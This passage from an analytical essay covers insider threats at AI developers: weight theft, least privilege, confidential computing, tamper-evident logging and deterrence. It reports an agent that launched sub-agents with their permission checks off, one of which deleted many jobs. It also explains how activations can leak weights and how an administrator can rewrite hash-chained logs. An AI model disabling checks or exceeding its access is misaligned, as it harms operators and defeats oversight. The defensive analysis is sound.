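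If the two companies employed 10,000 people between them, and Coxon's statement meant a 90% chance that at least one was a spy, *p* would be about 0.023%, or one spy per 4,300 employees. If 200 of the 10,000 could copy weights, and spies were no more likely than anyone else to be in that group, the chance that it contained a spy would be about 4.5%. A competent intelligence service would try to get its agents into that group, so the real chance would be higher if Coxon is right. Even so, someone could be nearly certain that a large company employs a spy and still think its weights are probably safe from that spy.

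None of these sources argues that the risk is negligible, which is unsurprising because most of their authors study security or threats from AI. A sceptic could cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. In 2024, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was then among the most capable, and arguably a second. It was referring to the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, which began with copies that the developers had chosen to share, so the two statements are compatible if such leaks aren't theft. A sceptic could also argue that theft carries heavy legal risks, that few buyers could run a frontier model, and that a stolen copy soon goes out of date.

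These are good reasons to expect few thefts by employees acting alone for money. They apply less to states, which can protect their agents from prosecution by bringing them home and may have the computers to run a stolen model.

It is hard to tell from companies' spending priorities whether their leaders doubt the insider threat. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by AsiaOne, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so tense. Such pressure would explain weak security even at a company whose leaders thought the risk was high. OpenAI says it invests heavily in protection against insiders, and one of its executives reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026.

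### The data that would narrow the range most

The number of people who can copy a leading model is uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten, and companies could resolve this by disclosing how many staff have each level of access. The share of misuse that companies detect may be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. *p* is the most uncertain, since rates from other fields range from one in a million to nearly one in 100.

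A developer could measure the rate of snooping fairly cheaply. It could draw a random sample of the occasions on which staff opened users' conversations, ask an independent reviewer to check the reason for each, and publish the share that were improper. If 3,000 sampled accesses included no improper ones, a rate above one in 1,000 would be unlikely. The sample has to be random, because investigating only cases that drew complaints would reproduce the weakness of the Minnesota figures.

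Counting thefts of weights wouldn't work nearly as well, because thefts are too rare. To show that the annual rate is below 0.01% per person, developers would need about 30,000 person-years with no thefts, and would have to be sure of detecting every one. With 2,000 people able to copy leading models, that would take 15 years.

It would be quicker to measure the things that make theft possible. A developer could count how many staff report suspicious approaches and how many applicants turn out to have false identities. Delaney and colleagues recommend reporting how many people a company's insider-risk programme has flagged, along with every violation of security rules, whether or not it was found to be malicious. They want most of this to go to regulators in confidence, because the details could help a malicious insider. A regulator that received such figures from every large developer could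 pool them to help study events too rare for one company to study alone.

Delaney and colleagues suggest that a low number of flagged people, together with thorough vetting and strong deterrence, supports the case that a company is safe. On its own, a low number could equally mean that nobody is looking for misuse. The best way to tell is to stage misuse and record how often the security team notices. In each test, a trusted employee tries to copy a dummy checkpoint or open a planted conversation without warning the team. If the team noticed only two of twenty such tests, it would have good grounds for multiplying its recorded misuse by about ten, though the tests would not show how many staff are dishonest.

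## Least privilege: limiting who can read, change or run a model

A developer has limited control over how honest its staff are, but it can decide how many of them have access to a model. If each person has a 0.01% chance of stealing a model in a given year, cutting the number who can copy it from 200 to 20 lowers the annual chance of a theft from about 2% to 0.2%.

Least privilege means giving each person only the access their current task needs, and only for as long as they need it. For example, an engineer repairing a storage fault might get permission to move files but not to open them, and would lose that permission when the repair was finished. Without the time limit, people accumulate permissions as they change jobs.

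Two related rules govern how people use the access they have. Separation of duties divides a process so that nobody controls all of it. For example, the engineer who trains a model can't also sign it for release. Multi-party authorisation requires at least two people to approve a single sensitive action, such as copying a checkpoint. A company where any of 2,000 employees could copy the weights with a colleague's approval would be using multi-party authorisation but would barely be applying least privilege.

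Suppose 20 people can request a copy of the weights, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of being dishonest. The chance that at least one is dishonest is about 2%, while the chance that at least two are is about 0.02%. A two-person rule could therefore make theft about 100 times less likely, but only if honest colleagues refuse every improper request. If they approve half of them without looking closely, the chance of a theft is about 1%, so the rule only halves the risk. Two people who always approve each other's requests may also start to collude. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) repeats advice from NIST, the US standards agency, to consider rotating the job of approver for this reason.

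### A researcher who needs activations

An interpretability researcher who wants to know whether a model recognises a dangerous request before refusing it might need the activations from one layer for 10,000 prompts of 100 tokens each. If the layer produces 8,192 two-byte numbers per token, those activations take up about 16 gigabytes.

RAND recommends giving most users interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, rather than the weights themselves. Giving the researcher the weights would be easiest, because they could use familiar software and change the experiment whenever they liked. But they would then hold the whole model, perhaps a terabyte or more, when they need only 16 gigabytes of activations.

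With a restricted interface, the researcher would submit the prompts and a layer number, and a server would return the activations. The developer could limit which layers the researcher sees and how much data they receive. It would need to choose these limits carefully, because activations can reveal weights. Many steps in a model multiply a list of *h* numbers, **x**, by a matrix of weights, **W**, to produce another list, **y**:

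**y** = **Wx**

Someone who collects *h* independent examples of **x**, along with the matching **y**s, can arrange them as the columns of two matrices, **X** and **Y**, and solve for the weights:

**W** = **YX**⁻¹

**Y** contains as many numbers as **W**, so anyone stealing weights this way must take out at least as much data as the weights contain. A quota far below the model's size would protect most of the model even if the designers had overlooked this attack. The experiment's 16 gigabytes would be under 2% of a one-terabyte model.

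However, an interface supports only the experiments its designers anticipated. A researcher who wants to alter activations partway through a computation needs a new function, and somebody has to check that the function doesn't leak weights.

A sealed environment is more flexible because the researcher sends code to the weights and receives only the results. Thiergart and colleagues propose "Weight Enclaves", isolated systems that would run only tested and signed software, for interpretability research on the most sensitive models. The researcher might take away a graph of a few kilobytes instead of 16 gigabytes of activations.

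However, the proposal bans interactive coding inside the enclaves, and interpretability researchers often work by trying something, looking at the result and trying again. An experiment that needed 30 rounds, with each review taking a working day, would take six weeks instead of perhaps an afternoon. Reviewers could also miss code that hides weights in its results, so the developer would still need to limit how much data leaves the enclaves.

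The best arrangement is probably a restricted interface for routine experiments and a sealed environment for unusual ones. Researchers could develop their code on a public model before submitting it for review, so that they submit it only once or twice. With this arrangement, very few people would need to hold the weights.

### Confidential computing

Someone has to administer the sealed environment, and an administrator who controls a server's operating system can normally read everything in its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the processor. In a typical design:

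1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the processor.
2. When the machine starts, the processor performs the hardware attestation described earlier, signing a hash of the software that loads.
3. A separate key server checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved software.
4. If they match, the key server sends the key that decrypts the weights, encrypted so that only that processor can use it.
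5. The processor decrypts the weights in protected memory, runs the model, and encrypts the results before the rest of the machine can read them.

An administrator who copied the server's memory would get only encrypted data. Installing spying software in the protected part would change the hash, so the key server would withhold the key.

Current AI chips fall short of this. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips relies on a secure area in a separate processor, so a weakness there could expose the model. Commercial designs also don't try to resist physical attacks, which data-centre staff are well placed to attempt, and can't prevent "composition attacks", in which someone combines several permitted operations to extract data that no single operation would reveal.

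Thiergart and colleagues consider two remedies promising. One is a research design called Ascend-CC, in which the AI chip protects its own memory and checks the sequence of tasks, so that nobody has to trust the separate processor. The other restricts the chip to larger, prebuilt operations checked for leaks both individually and in combination. The second would make the developer's software more complicated, but it needs no help from chip makers, whose new hardware protections take years to reach the market.

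Confidential computing reduces the number of people a developer has to trust with the weights, from every administrator to those who run the key server or decide which software to approve. Even perfect hardware would leave the weights exposed to these people, so multi-party authorisation is most useful for their decisions. Confidential computing does not protect against an insider who misuses permission to run the model.

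### Security levels and the people who work under them

RAND defines five security levels (SLs) by the most capable attacker a developer could withstand. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, SL2 opportunistic professional hackers, and SL3 criminal gangs and insiders. SL4 is meant to stop standard operations by the most capable states, and SL5 those states' top-priority operations.

RAND introduces restricted interfaces at SL3. Its most urgent recommendations for developers include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, setting up an insider-threat programme and adopting confidential computing. SL3 would still not protect a developer from every insider, because an engineer working for a foreign intelligence service has a state's help and is better thought of as part of an SL4 or SL5 attack.

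Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from leading AI companies. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

The draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access at SenL-1 to custody of the weights at SenL-5. Staff at every level would complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. At the top two levels, the company would also interview the employee and their referees. It would repeat the screening every 18 months for SenL-1 and every 13 months for SenL-5.

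Restrictions on staff also increase with each level. People at SenL-3 would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at SenL-4 would also have to give notice of travel. Custodians at SenL-5 would face restrictions even after leaving the company. Two people, at least one of them a custodian, would have to approve any sensitive operation on the weights. Only custodians could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people would have to be present at all times.

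These rules would make it much harder for one person to steal a model, but they depend heavily on vetting. Thiergart and colleagues accept that a private company can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and leave open whether SL5 is possible without government help. They also count misaligned AI models as a kind of insider, but the draft contains no measures specific to such models.

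### What developers say they do

Anthropic has published the most detail about its controls. Its February 2026 risk report lists ten, including approval by a second employee for access to weights, hourly re-authentication for staff with privileged cloud accounts, and a rule that only approved devices can connect to systems holding weights. The report still excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the security standard, and says defending against them would take more investment than Anthropic has made so far.

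Until May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". About a week before it first put the standard into effect, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, reports that the exclusion was still there in August 2026. Anthropic said that no frontier developer could yet keep out sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. It listed the same ten controls but redacted caveats on six of them without saying which, so readers can't tell whether the two-person rule has important exceptions.

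Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, including data poisoning, as low. That rating presumably depends on other evidence, such as how hard it is to plant misaligned behaviour, because the weight-security standard isn't claimed to stop the insiders best placed to do it.

Anthropic has since reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Standing access is permanent, so its holders don't have to request it for each task. The reduction was part of a company-wide security programme that began in April. Anthropic gives no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how large the reduction was.

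Two incidents in the August report concern permission to run a model. In April, contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw to get a key to several Anthropic models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. Anthropic says nobody reached the weights or customer data, and that it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

In the other incident, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms for 11 months. Roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had this unfiltered access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. Some contractors who test safeguards may have needed unfiltered access, but it is hard to believe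 that all 50,000 did.

AI agents can also have more access than they need. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks this agent meant to delete only its own jobs. If it had been able to delete only those, it would have done no harm here, even with its checks off.

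Other developers have published less. OpenAI said in 2024 that access to storage containing model weights required approval from several people and expired after a set time. Its 2025 safety framework, as Delaney and colleagues note, calls for safeguards that withstand malicious people inside and outside the company. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends stronger protection for more capable models, using RAND's levels. Meta said in 2025 that it would restrict access to a high-risk model to a core research team, and xAI said it could stop a motivated thief without state backing. None of these documents gives the number of people who can read or change the weights.

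### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. According to Delaney and colleagues, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, on the risks of using their models internally.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access or changes to model weights count as such an incident only if they result in death or injury. A developer that caught an employee copying a model before anyone was hurt might therefore have no duty to report it under that provision.

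Under the European Union's code of practice, signatories should check the backgrounds of staff who can read or write unreleased weights, and should describe all their security measures to the EU's AI Office. The code binds only the companies that sign it, but other developers must still show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

Delaney and colleagues propose one reporting standard for all three sets of rules. A developer would assess means by comparing how much its internal models and public models help with dangerous work. For motive, it would describe its vetting and any security violations. For opportunity, it would report the staff counts by access level mentioned earlier, including counts for retired models that are still highly capable. If new evidence seriously undermined the case that internal use was safe, the developer would have 14 days to send regulators a full update.

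Delaney and colleagues want the insider material to go to regulators in a confidential annex, and compare it to the results of penetration tests (staged attacks on a company's own systems), which companies rarely publish. The comparison is convincing for monitoring methods and vetting criteria, but less convincing for staff counts. An insider would probably gain little from learning that 40 people rather than 400 can copy the weights, while the public would learn a lot about how seriously the company takes least privilege.

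Counts of staff with access could mislead regulators if developers include only people who hold a permission at the time. Someone who can grant themselves access in five minutes should count as having it, and so should anyone who controls an automated account that has it. Delaney and colleagues also want developers to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain anything they leave out. They acknowledge that the reports will be useful only if regulators have enough expertise to assess them.

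### Does tight access slow research too much?

Security work can take people as well as time away from research. During its 2026 programme, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer, so much of the disruption was temporary. In November, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks for safety and security work, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be extended, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

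The strictest rules would have permanent drawbacks. Under the SL5 draft, each enclave would have to be in a single building, and anyone who needed to move more data than its outgoing connection allowed would have to carry it on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

Safety researchers have a particularly strong case against tight access limits. Interpretability researchers need more access than most product engineers, so a rule based on the sensitivity of access would restrict them most. If a developer releases a new model on schedule while they wait for permission to examine it, tighter security could make the public less safe. The developer could reduce this risk by reviewing access requests for safety experiments first and by not releasing a model until the researchers have had time to study it.

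Most staff never need to see the weights, though, so restricting access should have little effect on their work. If a restriction prevents theft but interrupts a few dozen researchers, it makes more sense to build those researchers a better interface than to give hundreds of people the weights.

### Does secrecy give a few people too much power?

Limiting who can examine a model protects confidentiality but could weaken integrity, because fewer people can notice tampering. If only ten custodians could inspect the weights, a conspiracy would need to include or deceive only those ten people.

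Developers can avoid much of this conflict by granting permission to read, change and run a model separately. Very few people need permission to change a released checkpoint. Many more could safely run tests on it, see its activations through an interface, and check that its hash matches the approved one. An auditor outside the team that built the model could use a sealed environment to compare the weights with an earlier checkpoint, without being able to take a copy.

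Developers also need to keep some details of their security secret, but not the basic rules. For example, a company can publish who must approve a change to a model without revealing how it monitors the approvers.

### Leaders who can override the rules

A chief executive may be able to order an administrator to grant access, or dismiss one who refuses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which governs how the company manages catastrophic risks, recommends that once AI can automate AI research, controls should restrict everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone, although it has made some commitments that depend on what its competitors do.

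One way to enforce such a rule is to give outsiders part of a cryptographic key. Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published a method for this in 1979. Suppose the secret key *s* decrypts the weights, and the company wants any four of five people to be able to recover it. It chooses random numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and gives each person one point on the curve:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*² + *cx*³

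Four points determine the curve, and therefore *s*, which is its value when *x* is zero. Someone with only three points can't learn anything about *s*, provided the company does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number. If three of the key-holders are executives and two are outsiders, the executives can't decrypt the weights without an outsider's point. The company could use a similar scheme for the key that signs approved models, so that executives couldn't secretly release an altered one.

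The arrangement has practical weaknesses. If two of the five are unavailable, nobody can recover the key. Outsiders who don't understand a request may approve whatever the company asks. The outsiders also have no control over weights that someone has already decrypted. A chief executive could also have staff train another model on computers outside the system, but that would require many people's help and be much harder to hide than a private instruction to one engineer.

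Approval by the board or an outside body suits changes to the rules better than daily operations. A company could require the board's consent before anyone replaced a key-holder or weakened the two-person rule, and delay any change by two weeks to give directors time to object. This works only if the directors are independent of the chief executive and use their powers. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects board members and can request an external review of the company's risk reports. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

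Employees who receive an improper order also need somewhere safe to report it. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, but these protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An infrastructure engineer told by the chief executive to swap a checkpoint might not qualify, and would then have to rely on general whistleblower law. A better law would protect anyone with access to the weights.

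A channel for reporting improper orders is useful only if somebody honest knows that one has been given. If one administrator can change a model alone, a chief executive who wants an improper change has to persuade or threaten only that person. Under a two-person rule, the chief executive must also win over a second person, whom the administrator can consult before obeying.

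## Access logging and audit deterrence

Some people will need to copy models, change them or open users' conversations, however strict a developer's access rules are. An access log records who did what to which file or system, and when, so the developer can check afterwards how those people used their access. The log may also discourage misuse if staff expect somebody to read it.

### What to record

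A company can keep plenty of logs and still be unable to reconstruct an incident. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) notes that the facts about a deployed language model are often scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. The paper proposes a single chronological record that links each change to whoever made it and whoever approved it. The record would include waivers of the usual rules and changes to a chatbot's prompts, so it would have covered the unauthorised edits to Grok's prompts.

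This record is mainly for investigating harm to the public, such as a bank's chatbot giving a customer bad mortgage advice. Catching insiders requires more detail about access. For a copied checkpoint, a useful entry would give the model's hash, the amount of data, its destination, the reason and the approver. It would also show whether the employee made the copy or an AI agent did so under the employee's login. The log should also include refused requests, because when someone tries a dozen locked folders before finding an open one, most of the evidence is in the refusals. When an engineer opens a conversation, the entry should identify it without repeating its text, so that the log doesn't become a second store of private data.

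### Who controls the log

Insiders who misuse their access have a reason to tamper with the logs that record it. Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at a New York technology company, downloaded gigabytes of its confidential data in December 2020 while interviewing for a job elsewhere. *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) describes how he changed the company's log retention rules and renamed sessions to make his coworkers appear responsible. He then joined the team repairing the damage and sent the company an anonymous ransom demand for about $1.9 million.

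Chaining hashes makes this kind of tampering visible. The logging program stores each entry, *e*ᵢ, with a hash of that entry and the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = Hash(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

If someone alters entry 500 in a hash-chained log, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Deleting the entry breaks the link between 499 and 501. Hash chaining takes little time. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) measured tens of microseconds per event for one such program, which detected every alteration, reordering, insertion and deletion in 2,000 randomised trials. Hash chains detect such changes by design, so the trials mainly show that the program has no obvious bugs.

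A hash chain does not protect against an administrator who controls both the log and the program that checks it. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic designs, acknowledges this weakness in the system's log. The administrator can rewrite the log from any point and recompute all the later hashes. They can also delete the most recent entries, because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. To detect either change, someone else must hold a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries. For example, the log server could send both to an outside auditor every minute. If an administrator later rewrote last week's entries, the new hashes wouldn't match the auditor's.

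Checking a long chain is slow, because the auditor has to work through every entry between two hashes. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach arrange the hashes in a tree instead. The program hashes the entries in pairs, then pairs and hashes the results until a single hash remains at the top. An auditor who knows the top hash can check an entry with only one other hash from each level, and a log of 80 million entries has 27 levels. In their tests, proving that a log of that size contained a particular entry took 3 kilobytes of data, compared with about 800 megabytes for a chain.

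Crosby and Wallach assume that the organisation running the log may be dishonest, and they stress that tampering will go undiscovered if nobody checks. Their method can't reveal an event that was never logged. An administrator who switches off logging, copies a model and switches logging back on leaves a valid chain. The best protection is to have the system that releases the weights write the log entry before releasing them, and to have different people run the log. In a confidential-computing design, for example, the key server could withhold the key until an outside log had confirmed the entry.

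### The act and its purpose

Even a complete and accurate log records what someone did but not why. An engineer who opens a conversation to fix a fault and one who opens it to spy on a former partner may leave identical entries. Minnesota's auditors, for instance, could not tell from the log which of the odd-looking searches were police work.

Other records can help show why someone accessed data. UNC Health explains in *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* that its software links personnel data to the log of access to patient records to flag employees who look up coworkers, relatives, neighbours or well-known people. An AI developer could compare each conversation an employee opens with its list of pending support requests, and each copied checkpoint with its schedule of approved jobs.

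Johns Hopkins, an American hospital group, uses monitoring software from Protenus. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Don’t Access That Medical Record If You Don’t Have To* (2018), the software analyses over 30 million accesses a day and sends the privacy office 20 to 40 cases a month. The office had identified 237 violations in about two and a half years. If the monthly figure held throughout, the office investigated between 600 and 1,200 cases and confirmed roughly 20% to 40% of them. The unconfirmed 60% to 80% is far above the 1% to 3% false-alarm rate that Protenus has advertised, although some of those cases may have been real misuse that the office couldn't prove. Confirming 20% to 40% of cases is still very good for a search through tens of millions of accesses a day.

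### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that staff at an AI developer open conversations or model files a million times a year, and that ten of these accesses are misuse. The developer has a detector that catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags only 0.1% of legitimate accesses. In a year it would produce:

true alarms = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The chance that a given alarm is genuine is 9 in 1,009, or about 0.9%. In general, if *b* is the share of accesses that are misuse, *d* the share of misuse that the detector catches and *f* the share of legitimate accesses that it flags:

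chance that an alarm is genuine = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

A manager who hears that a misuse detector correctly clears 99.9% of legitimate accesses may assume that an engineer it flags is almost certainly guilty. This assumption ignores how rare misuse is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

Reducing false alarms would help far more than catching more misuse, since even a detector that missed nothing would add only one true alarm a year. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.01% of legitimate accesses instead of 0.1%, the chance that an alarm was genuine would rise to about 8%. For half of all alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million.

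Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) shows that when intrusions are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Its example is a small network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected that a security officer faced with mostly false alarms would soon ignore them all, even with enough time to investigate each one. He based this on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had yet run the experiment in computer security.

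However, a thousand alarms a year is only about four per working day, which one reviewer could manage. By checking 0.1% of all accesses, that reviewer would see nine of the year's ten cases of misuse. The alarms can't prove guilt, but they are very useful for choosing which accesses to review. Reviewer inattention is a more serious problem. Staging realistic cases of misuse for reviewers to find could help, much as airports insert images of imaginary weapons into the X-ray scans their staff check.

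The calculation also depends on what the developer monitors. Staff might copy a leading model's weights only a few hundred times a year, which is few enough for a person to review each time without needing a detector.

### Stated reasons and random checks

Some police forces ask users to justify their searches. The Associated Press reports that Florida's highway patrol requires troopers to select a reason from a menu before searching the state's driver database. A menu prevents meaningless entries like the "la la la la" that one Virginia officer typed, but a dishonest user can choose the most plausible option. A stated reason is much more useful when a computer can compare it with a record that the user doesn't control. For example, an engineer might have to give the number of a customer's support request, and the system could refuse access if the request was closed or concerned somebody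 else.

Police in Miami-Dade County adopted random checks after several scandals. The department audits searches every quarter and may ask any officer to explain a search. Because the checks are random, nobody can learn which patterns to avoid. Random checks work well against habitual snooping but badly against a single act. If reviewers check 1% of accesses at random and recognise every improper one, somebody who snoops once has a 1% chance of being caught, while somebody who does it 333 times, like the New Zealand police employee described earlier, has a 96% chance. If reviewers recognise only half of the improper accesses they see, the chance of catching that employee is still 81%.

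Checks also need to be frequent. McCann's *EHR audit catches snooping employee* describes a pharmacist at a San Francisco hospital who looked through patients' records for a year before an audit in October 2014. The hospital first identified 14 affected patients and eventually notified 844.

### AI reviewers

Language models can read far more of a log than people can, and can combine evidence from messages, logins and file transfers. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten models on 51 days of simulated records from an invented company, 96.4% of which were innocuous. The main test involved a disgruntled insider and a malicious one, who copied files in bulk, compressed them, and then moved them out over several days.

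All ten models identified both insiders. During an earlier period when nobody had done anything wrong, the best models flagged one of 48 employees (2.1%), while the worst flagged 39 (81.3%).

Most of the models also failed to distinguish the culprit from a victim. The malicious insider phoned a colleague called Chris and then logged in to Chris's account from an unfamiliar device. Every model connected the call to the login, but eight of the ten still treated Chris as a suspect. The two that cleared him detected that he had been working normally on his own devices the same day. Flynt ran this test in March 2026, and newer models may well do better. The test covered only one simulated company, so it can't establish an error rate for a real one.

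Other detectors learn what ordinary activity looks like and flag departures from it. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) trained a language model on simulated descriptions of innocent employees' working days. The worse the model predicted the description of a new day, the higher that day's suspicion score.

That score partly reflected who the employee was, because each text included profile details, such as the person's place in the organisation and personality scores, as well as what they did that day. The full score ranked an insider's day of misuse above one of the same person's normal days 68% of the time, where chance would be 50%. This rose to 85% when the score covered only behaviour. A company that used the full score might therefore investigate people for having an unusual job or personality.

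Explanations of why a detector raised an alarm may not help. Researchers can look for patterns inside the model that are more active on days of misuse and present them as the reason for an alarm, but Angdembay found that the patterns depended heavily on which employees served as the comparison. In one analysis, the five chosen patterns were active on only 14 of 73 new days of misuse, all from two people. Removing such patterns from a model is meant to test whether they matter, but the result often depended on a technical choice in the comparison. Angdembay concludes that an alert is not evidence of misconduct, a caution that also applies to human reviewers.

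A developer could reasonably let a model choose which accesses a person should examine, but not whom to discipline. The model would need to read logs, support requests and perhaps private messages, so least privilege should apply to it too.

### Costs to privacy and whistleblowing

Reviewers often can't judge whether an engineer had a good reason to open a conversation unless they read some of it. This exposes the user's conversation to another person, so a developer should log the reviewers' access too. Monitoring can also intrude on employees' privacy. A system that links personnel files to activity, as UNC Health's does, needs records of who employees' relatives and neighbours are. A developer could avoid much of this intrusion by first checking access against support requests and job schedules, and looking at an employee's personal connections only after something else has raised suspicion.

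Access logging puts whistleblowers at particular risk. An employee who suspects their company is hiding a dangerous test result may open files outside their usual work, late in the evening, and save copies. A detector would probably rate this behavior as highly suspicious. Even if the employee then reported the result anonymously, managers could search the log for everyone who had opened the relevant file.

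Companies have some reason to suspect people who claim to be whistleblowers. After the FBI searched his home, Sharp posed as one and gave journalists a false account of the breach he had caused. The company's shares fell about 20%. But a developer can investigate a false claim without letting the accused managers read the log. It could have reviewers report to the board or an outside body, require managers to give a written reason for every search of the log, and forbid any search meant to identify the source of a lawful report.

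### How deterrence works

A log might prevent misuse even if reviewers rarely find any, provided that staff expect to be caught. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker described crime as a choice that depends on its expected costs and benefits. In a simple version of this theory, a person misuses access only if

*G* > *p* × *S*

where *G* is what they expect to gain, *p* is the chance they think they have of being caught, and *S* is what they would lose. *p* is a belief, so secret monitoring that catches many people may deter nobody.

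Suppose an engineer values satisfying their curiosity at $50 and would lose $200,000 if dismissed. A chance of detection above one in 4,000 should deter them. Police officers know that their searches can be audited and that they could be fired for misuse, according to the Associated Press, yet some still look up neighbours and celebrities. These officers may believe the chance of detection is close to zero, or may not think about it at all. They may also expect a mild punishment. Denver's independent police monitor found that most of the 25 officers punished for misusing databases over ten years had received at most a reprimand.

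For theft, by contrast, the gain can exceed the punishment. Someone who expects $5 million for a stolen model and would regard prison and a ruined career as a $3 million loss has a reason to steal it even if detection is certain. The developer can remove that reason only by catching the thief before the sale.

### Certainty and severity

In Becker's theory, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the punishment. Most criminologists now think that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. A 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin found good evidence that people respond to the risk of being caught, but little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences deters much crime.

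The severity of punishment does have some effect. In 2007 the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied a California law under which people with two serious convictions faced at least 25 years in prison for a third felony. They estimated that the law reduced felony arrests in this group by 17% to 20%, a modest effect for such a severe penalty.

The evidence that certain punishment deters is also mixed. A Hawaiian programme jailed people on probation briefly and promptly after every violation. In a randomised trial published in 2009, participants were less than half as likely as the control group to be arrested for a new crime within a year. A later trial of the same approach, with about 1,500 people in four other states, found no overall reduction in new arrests.

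Most of this research concerns people who had already broken the law, many of whom had far less to lose than an AI engineer does. A well-paid engineer might fear losing their job and reputation more than a longer sentence, which would make the chance of detection even more important. A company can make detection seem more likely by telling staff how many people it has caught, without naming them. Facebook kept its dismissals secret for years, so they could deter only employees who heard about them internally.

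### The hospital trial

The hospital trial mentioned earlier, which ran from January to July 2018, is the closest experiment to the problem facing AI developers. Jiang and colleagues report that the medical centre caught 444 employees, emailed 219 of them a warning on the night of the offence, and sent the other 225 nothing. Four of the warned employees (2%) offended again before the end of July, compared with 90 of the others (40%). The centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

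A drop from 40% to 2% is very large for a single email. The paper describes the message as little more than a notice that the employee had opened a record without a known work purpose, and that doing so violates privacy. A copy of the trial's registration, MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, quotes a much more alarming sample email. It named the patient, said that the privacy office was investigating a potential breach, and demanded answers to a list of questions within five days. Detection had been a vague possibility to recipients, but it seemed nearly certain once they learned that the hospital could see what they did, had noticed it the same day and was taking it seriously.

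The trial is therefore good evidence that catching people quickly stops them from repeating the offence. It gives no direct evidence about deterring people who have not been caught, who will make up most of a developer's staff.

The paper also gives only weak evidence about whether the warning emails stop new kinds of misuse. The 90 unwarned repeat offenders committed 326 further violations, 313 of which involved the same patient as the first one. Many of these employees may have been following a relative's or friend's treatment. The other 13 violations involved a different patient, and the warned group had none of this kind. The paper doesn't report how many people committed these 13. If only three people did, there is about a 13% chance that all three would have landed in the unwarned group even if the emails had no effect.

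The emails may also have worked partly by informing people. The centre forbids staff to open a relative's record without prior written authorisation, even if the relative wouldn't mind. Some employees may not have known this, or may have thought that nobody cared. Protenus' *On-the-Spot Intervention 95% Effective in Reducing Healthcare Employees’ Unauthorized Access to PHI* (2022) says that the researchers expected education to stop first-time offenders. An engineer who already knows that they shouldn't read a stranger's chats would learn less from such an email.

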